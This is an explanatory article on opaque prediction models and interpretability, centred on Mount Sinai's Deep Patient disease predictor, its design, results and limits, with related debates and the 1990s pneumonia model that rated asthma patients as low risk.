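# Opaque AI models in medicine and credit: Deep Patient and the search for explanations

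## What makes a model opaque, and what an explanation of it would be

A prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a number. Hospitals use these models to estimate who will develop a disease, and lenders use them to estimate who will fail to repay a loan. Some models add up a handful of points, which a clerk could do by hand. Others perform millions of arithmetic steps on hundreds of facts. These larger models often predict well, but neither their users nor their builders can say why a given patient or applicant got a given score. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box, because people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow how it gets from one to the other. The best-known example in medicine is Deep Patient, Mount Sinai's disease prediction model from 2016.

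The research field called "explainable AI" or "interpretability" tries to supply the missing reasons for a model's outputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it.

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how much each fact counts. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets them. It runs the formula on past cases with known outcomes, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, usually many times over.

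The usual measure of a model's predictions is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing the AUC requires only the scores and outcomes, so a model nobody understands can have an excellent one. Lipton argued that people ask for explanations when they care about something the performance measure leaves out, such as whether a score discriminates by race.

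### A linear score and a two-input network

A heart-risk score might give two points for smoking, three for an earlier heart attack and one for each decade of age over fifty. This score is linear, meaning that it multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Smoking adds two points regardless of the patient's age or medical history. A doctor can explain a patient's total by listing the points. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for building credit models with logistic regression, which computes a similar weighted sum and converts it into a probability.

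Each unit of a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). One common function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and the list of their values for one patient is the network's representation of that patient.

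Two hidden units are enough to break the link between a weight and a reason. Take two yes/no facts, a and b, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. To have something in mind, let a mean that a patient takes a certain drug, and b that the patient takes a second drug which doctors should always prescribe alongside it. The network is:

```
h1 = max(0, a + b - 1)
h2 = max(0, a + b)
output = h2 - 2*h1
```

Jurafsky and Martin work through the same network, with the hidden units numbered the other way round. It has only four possible patients:

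| a | b | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|----|----|--------|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For a patient who does not take the second drug, changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. For a patient who does take it, the same change lowers the output from 1 to 0. The effect of a averages to zero over the two situations, although a makes a difference to every patient. This reversal can't be seen from the weights on a, which are plus one in both hidden units. It happens because h1 stays at zero until both facts are true. When changing a makes both true, the change raises the output by 1 through h2 but lowers it by 2 through h1.

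No linear score can reproduce this behaviour. The scores for "neither drug" and "both drugs" have the same total as the scores for "only the first" and "only the second", whatever the weights, because each pair contains a once and b once. A linear score therefore cannot place both single-drug patients above a cut-off and the other two below it. Minsky and Papert published a proof of this limit in 1969. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, and all the single-drug patients and no others come to harm, every linear score has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, while the network's AUC is 1.

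This particular network can be described in plain words as "1 if the patient takes exactly one of the two drugs". But finding that description meant trying all four cases and recognising the pattern.

### What scale adds

That method quickly becomes impractical. With 100 yes/no facts, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples might interact as a and b do, and there are more than 10^30 possible patients to try.

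The hidden units could provide a shorter description of the model if each stood for one concept, such as "kidney trouble" or "recent surgery". A reader could then follow the prediction concept by concept. Some units do work this way, but many don't, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation. Its experiments use very small networks trained on artificial data, so the researchers know in advance which features (separate properties of the input) there are to store. Given five features and room for only two, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, as long as all five were often present together. When the features were rare, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions by representing each as a pattern across several units. These patterns overlapped. The overlap causes interference, but this does little harm because rare features seldom occur at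 the same time.

As a result, one concept spreads over many units, and one unit takes part in many concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and notes that this need not be a failure of training. Some sharing is unavoidable when concepts outnumber units. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting values can leave units with mixed roles even when units outnumber concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to work on concepts that do not correspond to any single direction in the space of hidden values. Most of this evidence comes from toy networks and language models, so researchers still need to check how far it applies to a particular hospital model. One attempt to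 do so uses sparse autoencoders inside a clinical prediction model.

Developers still know a model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and units. They wrote the training rule, and they can print every parameter. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield says that a programmer could review every parameter of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and still not learn why it made a certain move. In the same article, the computer scientist Alan Fern says that a strictly honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that no human could interpret it. Developers lack a description in terms of reasons, something like "exactly one of the two drugs", for a network with millions of parameters.

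### Burrell's three sources of opacity

People also call models black boxes when the mathematics is not the obstacle. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state does not disclose its model. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read even published code or statistics. The third is the nature of the learned model, whose calculations do not match the way people reason, which makes it opaque even to skilled readers.

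The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court or regulator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and an expert can read the file for a layperson who cannot. Neither remedy helps much if the file contains ten million parameters.

Secrecy alone can make a model opaque. An example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that COMPAS takes more than 130 factors and has a proprietary formula, but predicts no better than a public model with three rules about age and past crimes. If that is right, the public gains very little accuracy from the opaque model.

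### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Rudin's comparison suggests building a model that needs no separate explanation. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation, as with the heart-risk points. The alternative is to keep the opaque model and apply a second method after it has made a prediction, which gives a post-hoc explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes this as the difference between how a model functions and how it behaved.

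A linear model is not necessarily interpretable, though. No one can hold a weighted sum of five thousand facts in mind, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a large decision tree. Weights can also mislead. In his example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine.

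Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so every post-hoc explanation of a truly opaque model is wrong somewhere. If the explanation is right for 90% of people, a judge or doctor cannot tell whether the person in front of them belongs to the other 10%.

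She also disputes that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. When the data come as meaningful columns, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while a readable model let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

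Lipton is less sure, and warns that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term aim of better health care if it means giving up predictive power. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the weights by which some language networks combine parts of a text. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that use. Whether transparency reduces accuracy probably has to be settled task by task. Rudin's case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. It is harder to make for full hospital records, although the New York data were also messy and included free text.

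### One prediction or the whole model

Explanations also differ in scope. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls an account of a whole model global and an account of one prediction local. The two-drug network shows why the distinction matters. For a patient on the first drug only, "the score is 1 because of the first drug" is a fair local explanation, because without the drug the score would fall to 0. It is false as a statement about the model, because for a patient on both drugs the first one lowers the score. Accurate local explanations provide a global one only if somebody finds the rule behind them. Local explanations can also be unstable. Lipton notes that changing a single pixel of an image may produce a very different heat map of the regions that mattered.

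### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation of any scope can be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked, but users would soon make better decisions with them because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers.

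An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model computes them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never receives race as an input. Because race correlates with both, a second model could imitate its predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and would then wrongly explain that a man scored high because he is black. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of such a score.

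An explanation of a model needs a test that it can fail. Asking people whether it looks right is not enough, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a blunt test in which researchers replace the model's parameters with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the output stays the same, the explanation did not depend on the model's parameters. In another test, called erasure, researchers delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes.

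Erasure can miss inputs that matter, as the two-drug network shows. For a patient on both drugs, the network's output is 0. Deleting either drug changes the output to 1, but deleting both returns it to 0, as if neither had mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that each input contributes independently of the others, which they decline to endorse.

There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) noted this, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests make different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, and whether that is enough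 for its intended use.

### Who is asking

The purpose of an explanation depends on who wants it. Winfield, who was leading a working group on standards for explanation, told Scientific American that "transparency is not one thing". He meant that an elderly person with a care robot needs to understand different things about it than a safety tester or an accident investigator does.

A developer who wants to find a model's faults needs an explanation that is, above all, faithful to the model, and that preferably covers all of it. It hardly matters if the explanation is technical or ugly.

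A clinician with a few minutes to decide whether to act on a patient's risk score needs to know, among other things, what the score already takes into account. Rudin describes a similar problem in the courts, where COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to weigh it themselves, and many may not know that. Similarly, a doctor who has just noticed something at the bedside can't easily tell whether an opaque risk score already accounts for it.

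A patient or an applicant refused credit wants to know whether the decision was wrong and what would change it. According to Lipton, an explanation that lets people contest a decision must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to correct the decision if they are. A heat map does not meet these conditions, but "Your income is below our threshold" does if the lender will look at a payslip.

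Regulators are responsible for everyone the model scores, so a good explanation of one case is of little use to them. They need to know whether the model treats groups lawfully, with evidence that would hold up if the company that built the model challenged it. When the European Union was preparing new rules on automated decisions, Lipton considered it an open question how to prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

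## Deep Patient, the Mount Sinai disease predictor

Deep Patient takes a person's hospital records and returns a score for each of 78 diseases, estimating the chance that doctors will newly diagnose the person with that disease within a year. Miotto, Li and colleagues built the system at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and described it in *Deep Patient* (2016). The common approach at the time was to have a medical expert pick the facts that might predict a given disease and then fit a model to those facts. The team thought this scaled poorly and missed patterns that no expert had considered. They wanted a neural network to learn from the records a single description of each patient that could be used to predict any disease.

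### From a hospital file to 41,072 numbers

A hypothetical patient, a 52-year-old woman, has used Mount Sinai's hospitals since 2006. By the end of 2013, her file contains five entries for high blood pressure, two antidepressant prescriptions, nine white blood cell counts, one knee operation and several dozen notes.

The system turns this file into a long list of numbers. Every diagnosis code, drug, procedure and laboratory test has its own place in the list, with a number that records how often it occurs in her file. Her nine white blood cell counts are entered as a 9. The list leaves out the results of those tests, so it would be the same whether they were all normal or all alarming. It also leaves out dates, so nine tests in one week and nine tests in eight years both count as 9.

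The notes need more processing. A program finds the medical terms in them, discards any that the writer negated (as in "no chest pain") and flags those that concern a relative. This produced about two million distinct terms, too many to use directly. Miotto and colleagues therefore used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, and settled on 300 groups, or topics. Each note becomes a set of 300 proportions, one for each topic, and the woman's 300 numbers are the averages over all her notes.

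The team then dropped every descriptor that applied to more than 80% of patients or to fewer than five patients, which left 41,072. They scaled each descriptor's values to between 0 and 1. Nearly all of a patient's entries are zero, because nobody has had most diseases or taken most drugs. The data for this stage held about 200 million non-zero entries for some 700,000 patients, or fewer than 300 per patient.

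Up to this point, a person can tell what every number represents. A doctor who wonders about the 9 can open the file and find nine blood counts. Even a topic comes with a list of words, and a reader can often guess what they have in common.

### Three denoising autoencoders

The next stage compresses the 41,072 numbers into 500. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller set of hidden units. Because 500 values can't hold 41,072 unrelated ones, the network can only reproduce its input well by exploiting regularities, such as the tendency of people with a diabetes code to also have glucose tests and metformin prescriptions.

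Deep Patient uses a variant called the denoising autoencoder, which Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, had used as a building block for deep networks. During training, the procedure damages each patient's list by setting a random fraction of the entries to zero. If x is the full list and x' the damaged one, the network computes:

```
y = s(W x' + b)        the 500 hidden values
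z = s(W^T y + c)       the 41,072 reconstructed values

loss(x, z) = - sum over k of [ x_k log z_k + (1 - x_k) log(1 - z_k) ]
```

Here W is a table of 500 by 41,072 weights, and W^T is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The letters b and c stand for lists of constants, and s is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W, b and c to minimize the average loss over all patients.

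The loss compares the reconstruction with x, the undamaged record, although the network received only x'. Suppose the damage erased a patient's metformin entry, whose true value was 1. Reconstructing the entry as 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss (minus the natural logarithm of 0.9), while reconstructing it as 0.1 adds about 2.3. The network can't copy the erased entry, so it can reconstruct it well only from the other entries, perhaps the diabetes code and the glucose tests. Miotto and colleagues note that real records have such gaps, where nobody recorded a drug or a diagnosis, and that the random zeros imitate them.

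After training the first autoencoder, the team kept the half that computes y and ran every patient's undamaged list through it, which gave 500 values per person. A second autoencoder then learned to reproduce those values from a damaged copy, again through 500 hidden units, and a third did the same with the output of the second. The final output represents the woman as a list of 500 decimals between 0 and 1. The name "deep patient" originally referred to this list.

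The three encoders contain 21,036,000 weights (41,072 × 500 + 500 × 500 + 500 × 500) and 1,500 constants. Their training did not use the diagnoses that the system would later have to predict.

### Where the reasons disappear

The last stage consists of random forests. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction, and a random forest combines the predictions of many trees grown on random samples of the data. Miotto and colleagues grew 100 trees for each of the 78 diseases, or 7,800 in all, using 200,000 patients whose data had not been used to train the autoencoders.

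Suppose the woman gets a high score for heart failure and her doctor asks why. A single tree contains an answer of sorts, such as that unit 212 is above 0.37 and unit 48 is below 0.61. But nobody knows what unit 212 represents. Its value depends on 500 units in the layer below, each of which depends on 500 more, and each of those depends on all 41,072 entries. Reading off the largest weights would help only in the bottom layer, where the weights attach directly to drugs and diagnoses.

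So the first autoencoder makes the doctor's question unanswerable by turning named facts into unnamed mixtures. The forest adds a smaller problem by combining 100 trees that may each rely on different units. A forest trained on the original list would be tedious to read, but its trees would split patients by named facts, such as the number of insulin prescriptions.

This isn't surprising given the formula, which rewards hidden units for helping to rebuild the record but not for matching a medical concept. Some units may match one anyway, but the toy-network experiments on superposition suggest there would be a good deal of mixing when 500 units represent tens of thousands of descriptors.

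Miotto and colleagues called Deep Patient's features "not easily interpretable" and proposed to pair a working system with a feature-selection tool that would help clinicians understand what drove each prediction. They also planned to study which rules the network had found and whether any were new to medicine. The 2016 article contains neither the tool nor the study.

### The test on 76,214 patients

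Mount Sinai's data warehouse held about 4.2 million patients in March 2015, and roughly 1.2 million of them had at least one coded diagnosis. The team used records up to 31 December 2013 to predict the diagnoses of 2014. They used 700,000 patients for the autoencoders, 200,000 for the forests, 5,000 for tuning and 76,214 for the final test. Each patient belonged to only one group.

The team started with 231 disease categories and removed those with fewer than ten training patients. A practising physician then removed those that one could not expect to predict from the records alone. These were conditions that depend on social behaviour, such as HIV, or on outside events, such as injuries and poisoning, as well as categories that were too vague. The final list had 78 categories.

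Using separate patients and years for training and testing guards against the most obvious ways of overstating a model's performance, but three features of the design still limit what the results mean.

Deep Patient predicts new diagnosis codes in a patient's file, which is different from predicting the start of an illness. The 78 diseases include sickle cell anaemia, which is inherited and present from birth, so a "new" case of it in 2014 must be someone whose diagnosis first entered Mount Sinai's records that year.

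Every test patient also had at least one new diagnosis in 2014 and at least ten earlier records. The test therefore measured whether the system could tell people who were about to get one disease from people who were about to get a different diagnosis. A hospital that scored all its patients would also include people with no new diagnosis or fewer records, and it is hard to say whether the AUC would rise or fall.

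All the patients came from one hospital system. Miotto and colleagues said they wanted to evaluate the method on other institutions' records, but their article includes no external validation, which is a test on patients from an institution that supplied no training data. A later X-ray study that used Mount Sinai images showed how much a model's performance can depend on the hospital.

### Results

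The team tested what the autoencoders contributed by giving the same type of random forest several descriptions of the patients. One was the plain list of 41,072 descriptors. Another came from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that compresses data into a smaller number of weighted sums, in this case 100. The table gives the average AUC across diseases and the AUC for four individual diseases.

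| Disease | Deep Patient | Plain record | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 78 | 0.773 | 0.659 | 0.696 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.853 | 0.791 | 0.788 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.859 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| Rectal and anal cancer | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.907 | 0.794 | 0.861 |

Deep Patient had the highest AUC for every disease except cancers of the brain and nervous system, where PCA scored 0.757 and Deep Patient 0.742. No method reached 0.600, a score not far above guessing, for high blood pressure, diabetes without complications or disorders of blood fats. These are among the most common conditions in medicine.

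Unlike a person about to get a first diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes, a person about to receive the code for diabetes with complications has presumably often had the disease for years and built up a record of drugs and check-ups for it.

An AUC measures only how well a system ranks people. To act on a score, a hospital needs a cut-off, and the team chose 0.6. They then computed the F-score, which combines how many of the flagged patients got the disease with how many of the patients who got it had been flagged. It is the harmonic mean of these two shares, an average that stays close to the smaller one. Deep Patient's F-score was 0.181, more than double the 0.084 for the plain record. For a single disease, though, an F-score of 0.181 means that at least one of the two shares is no higher than 18%. The accuracy of 92.9% is not very informative, because few patients get any particular one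 of these diseases in a given year and a rule that flagged nobody would probably have been right even more often.

Another test evaluated the predictions patient by patient. For each patient who received a new diagnosis within a set period, the team checked whether the disease with the highest score was one the patient developed. Deep Patient's top prediction was correct for 39.2% of these patients over 30 days and 41.8% over 180 days, compared with 31.9% and 33.1% for predictions from the plain record. With 78 possible diseases, Deep Patient did far better than random picks would, but the article doesn't report how often always naming the most common disease would be correct. The percentages also apply only to people who received a new diagnosis, and a doctor using the system would not know in advance who they were.

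Miotto and colleagues also write that about 55% of the predictions were correct when the system suggested three or more diseases, but their table gives 28% to 29% for three suggestions. The 55% figure is correct only as a share of the best possible result. Most patients had fewer than three new diseases, so no system could have got all three suggestions right for them.

The team found the improvement over the plain record statistically significant in this test, but it is less clear how much of the improvement requires a deep network. A random forest usually considers a small random sample of the inputs for each question in a tree. When 99% of the entries are zero, most of the sampled inputs will be useless for most patients, so the plain record may have been easy to beat. The published comparison also doesn't include a simple scoring rule designed for one disease, so it doesn't settle Rudin's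 claim that interpretable models usually do about as well.

### The schizophrenia puzzle

Deep Patient became widely known through *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017), an article in MIT Technology Review. Knight wrote that the system had found patterns in the hospital's data "without any expert instruction" and was "incredibly good" at predicting disease. Much of the enthusiasm came from Joel Dudley, who led the Mount Sinai team. He said that other methods of predicting disease from records were pretty good, but "this was just way better", in a passage that Mount Sinai reprinted in *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*.

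Big Medium's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, a commentary on Knight's article, reproduces a passage reporting that Deep Patient seemed to anticipate schizophrenia surprisingly well. Knight wrote that physicians find the illness notoriously hard to predict, and that Dudley still did not know how the system did it. "We don't know how they work", Dudley said of such models. In *Artificial Intelligence Transforms the Future of Medicine*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, he repeated that "we don't know why it's predicting things so well".

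Some details in the press were inaccurate. Knight mentioned hundreds of variables, drawn partly from test results, but the system used 41,072 descriptors, none of which were test results. In Scientific American, Dudley spoke of 90 diseases and "very high accuracy". The phrase "without any expert instruction" fits the autoencoders but describes the rest of the system less well, because the forests learned from doctors' diagnoses and a physician had helped to choose the diseases.

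Deep Patient predicted schizophrenia well, with an AUC of 0.853, but most of what made the disease predictable was already in the plain record's counts of codes, drugs, tests and note topics. The same type of forest reached 0.791 from that record without the autoencoder. Measured from 0.5, the level of guessing, the plain record accounted for 0.291 of Deep Patient's 0.353, or about 82%. The share for the average disease was only 58%, so the network added relatively little for schizophrenia.

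This makes the puzzle smaller and easier to investigate. A researcher could explain the 0.791 by checking which descriptors the plain-record forest used most for schizophrenia, since every descriptor has a name. Only the remaining 0.062 would require examining the hidden units.

Part of the answer is probably that schizophrenia is diagnosed late. American diagnostic criteria require signs of illness for at least six months. Before then, a patient may see psychiatrists, take antipsychotic drugs or receive a provisional diagnosis, and notes from these visits would enter the topics. When physicians say that schizophrenia is hard to predict, they usually mean in people who are not yet visibly ill. It may be much easier to identify which patients with ten or more earlier records will get the code in the next year. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether patients with high Deep Patient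 scores were already in psychiatric care.

### What a test order adds to a record

A patient's record could also indicate a disease before a doctor diagnoses it, because doctors order tests when they suspect something. A system given only data on how often a patient had each test may still pick up that suspicion.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well such traces predict survival. They studied 272 common laboratory tests and all 669,452 patients aged up to 89 whom two large Boston hospitals had treated over one year. For each test, they compared how well two kinds of information predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later: the result, which reflects the patient's body, and the circumstances of the order, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

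Their main example is the white blood cell count. An abnormal count can indicate an infection, leukaemia or other illness. Yet patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, while patients tested at 4 pm had a rate of 91.4% if their count was abnormally high and 93.0% if it was abnormally low. This is because doctors rarely test anyone at 4 am unless they are worried. The gap was even wider for repeated tests. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with 95.3% of those with an abnormally high count after a gap of a year or more.

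Agniel and colleagues found that for 233 of 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival, regardless of the result. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die than others of the same age, sex and race. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. Of the 174 tests for which either the result or the circumstances of the order helped predict survival, the circumstances were the better predictor for 118.

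They deliberately used simple models, one test at a time, and did not try to predict survival as accurately as possible. They also point out that some substances in the blood vary with the time of day, so not every effect of the hour comes from doctors' behaviour. Conversely, researchers can mistake the effects of doctors' behaviour for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

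Deep Patient's input did not include the hour of each test or the interval between tests, so the model could not have used the 4 am effect. It did include the number of times each patient had each test, and the Boston data suggest that this alone is informative. In a 2017 talk, Miotto confirmed that the team had used the presence of tests and not their results, according to AuntMinnie's *'Deep patient' may point the way to better care*.

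The system's failures also fit the view that Deep Patient did well only where doctors were already suspicious. Miotto and colleagues explain its poor scores for high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes by saying that doctors screen for them with routine tests. If nearly everyone gets a test, having had it doesn't help identify who is about to fall ill, whereas having had a test that doctors reserve for worrying cases would.

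That explanation is possible but not established for Deep Patient. The article reports no version of the system without the test counts, and diagnoses, drugs and notes could account for most of its success. Such a comparison is feasible. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of a more recent prediction model, lists tests ordered on clinical suspicion among its sources of bias and includes control analyses of how much the pattern of testing contributes.

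The answer would matter to a clinician. A high score that reflects a pattern nobody has noticed is new information. If the score reflects tests that a colleague ordered last month because she was worried, it partly repeats that colleague's suspicion. This could still be useful, for instance when the next doctor has not read the whole file, but a doctor who takes the score for independent confirmation will count the same evidence twice.

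### Are doctors black boxes too?

Dudley did not think the lack of explanations should keep such systems out of hospitals. He told Scientific American that the opacity bothered him less as long as clinical trials could show the models to be safe, and added that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes". The comparison is fair, but it requires strong evidence, because drugs whose mechanism is unclear reach patients after trials in which some people take the drug and others don't. The 2016 study compared predictions with old records, and the predictions did not affect any patient's care.

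Vijay Pande, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, treated Knight's article as an example of misplaced fear. His essay, *Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare*, first appeared in the New York Times in January 2018. Pande argued that human intelligence has always been a black box. A doctor can name some of the data behind a diagnosis, but she can't say how her training, her mentors and half-remembered cases combined to produce it, and she may be unaware of some of these influences. Pande concluded that AI systems are more transparent than doctors because people can audit them and experiment on them.

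Berjon replied in *Fear the Black Box*, accusing him of unwarranted confidence and pointing to unstated steps in the argument. Even if AI is no more opaque than a human mind, that is a reason to trust it only if our reasons for trusting people also apply to machines. Many don't, since patients trust doctors partly because doctors can lose their licences, can be questioned by colleagues, and make familiar kinds of mistakes. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms*, an analysis article, accepts that clinicians often rely on intuition and don't weigh the evidence optimally. But it reports that many people place the burden of proof on machine learning because it is new.

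Pande's stronger argument is the one about experiments, and Deep Patient illustrates it. A typical patient has fewer than 300 non-zero entries. A researcher could delete them one at a time, run the system again and see which deletions lower the score for heart failure. Deleting every possible pair would take about 45,000 runs, which is not many for a computer. Researchers can't test a doctor this way because she would remember the earlier versions of the case.

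Deleting entries can show which facts a score depends on, but not whether that dependence makes medical sense. It can also miss facts that matter, because one fact can mask another's effect on the score, as happened in the two-drug network. Mount Sinai's published system had no tool for doing this. In 2018 Pande was describing one that somebody could build, so a doctor looking at a Deep Patient score would have had less to go on than a colleague's partial explanation.

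Dudley instead looked for clusters of patients with the same diagnosis and calculated what they had in common, he told Scientific American. He said this had turned up connections between diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, including signs that the diabetes drug metformin protects certain types of patients against Alzheimer's. That finding, if it holds up, is about patients and does not explain why the network gave one of them a high score.

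### What came after it at Mount Sinai

In his 2017 talk, Miotto reported updated results from a larger data set, with about 1.6 million patients for training and 100,000 for testing. The average AUC had risen slightly, to 0.79, and the AUC for schizophrenia was 0.88. According to AuntMinnie, he named two drawbacks: the representations of individual patients were not interpretable, and the system made too little use of time. When a listener asked for examples of patients helped by such analyses, Miotto said the question came a couple of years too early.

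The group's next major system, ConvAE, followed Dudley's interest in clusters. Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues, including Miotto and Dudley, presented it in *Deep representation learning of electronic health records to unlock patient stratification* (2020). ConvAE is a network for sorting people with the same disease into subtypes, and it used the records of 1,608,741 Mount Sinai patients. It keeps the codes in each record roughly in order, whereas Deep Patient counted them. It cuts each history into stretches of 32 items, detects local patterns within each stretch, and compresses the result with an autoencoder. Averaging over all of a patient's stretches gives a list of 100 numbers.

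The team compared ConvAE with older methods, including Deep Patient. They took patients with any of eight complex diseases, grouped them by their representations alone, and checked how well the groups matched the diagnoses. One measure was purity, which is higher when a group mostly contains people with the same disease. ConvAE scored 0.31 and Deep Patient 0.24. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are low, and most groups still mixed patients with different diseases.

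Landi and colleagues explained the subtypes by counting which diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures were most frequent in each, and a clinical expert reviewed the lists. They did not try to interpret the 100 numbers. People with type 2 diabetes fell into three groups: 18,325 with milder symptoms, 22,659 with damage to small blood vessels, for example in the kidneys, and 7,704 with severe heart and artery disease. Doctors can understand these descriptions, which partly agree with an earlier study of diabetes subtypes. However, the descriptions only summarize each group's members and do not explain why the network placed a particular patient in that group.

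ConvAE also identified a subtype of Alzheimer's disease made up of 399 patients whose illness had begun early. Their records stood out for brain scans, psychiatric services and tests for infections such as HIV and syphilis. Landi and colleagues think these entries appear because doctors don't expect Alzheimer's in younger people and first rule out other causes. If they are right, the subtype partly reflects what doctors suspected and how they searched for a diagnosis. ConvAE is a different network from Deep Patient, but it learned from the same hospital system's records.

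Miotto and colleagues left clinical use to future work, and Landi and colleagues did the same four years later. Deep Patient is the best-known opaque model in medicine, but it seems never to have left the research stage. There appears to be no public record of Mount Sinai or any other hospital using it to care for patients. Researchers have continued to build similar systems, including Delphi-2M.

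## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Two decades before Deep Patient, a team that included researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon had a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They considered trying it on patients but decided against it, because a simpler model had rated asthma patients as low risk and the network had probably learned to do the same.

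The project aimed to use facts available on arrival to estimate a patient's risk of dying, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and low-risk patients sent home. This would save money and be safer for the patients sent home, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, building each model from 9,847 cases and testing it on 4,352 others. Rich Caruana, one of the team, later applied a new kind of model to data from the same patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which also explains why the project's neural network was not used on patients.

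The neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one data set and a lead of about 0.02 on another. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had presented a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

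The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model used to decide who goes home would have given asthma patients a low risk score because of this treatment, and the score would then have been a reason to withhold it from them.

### Why the team dropped the network

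Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural networks had certainly found it too. The team knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients or deleting the asthma entry. But they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get prompt treatment, and a network could then treat pregnancy as protection against pneumonia. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which someone could set to zero or make positive.

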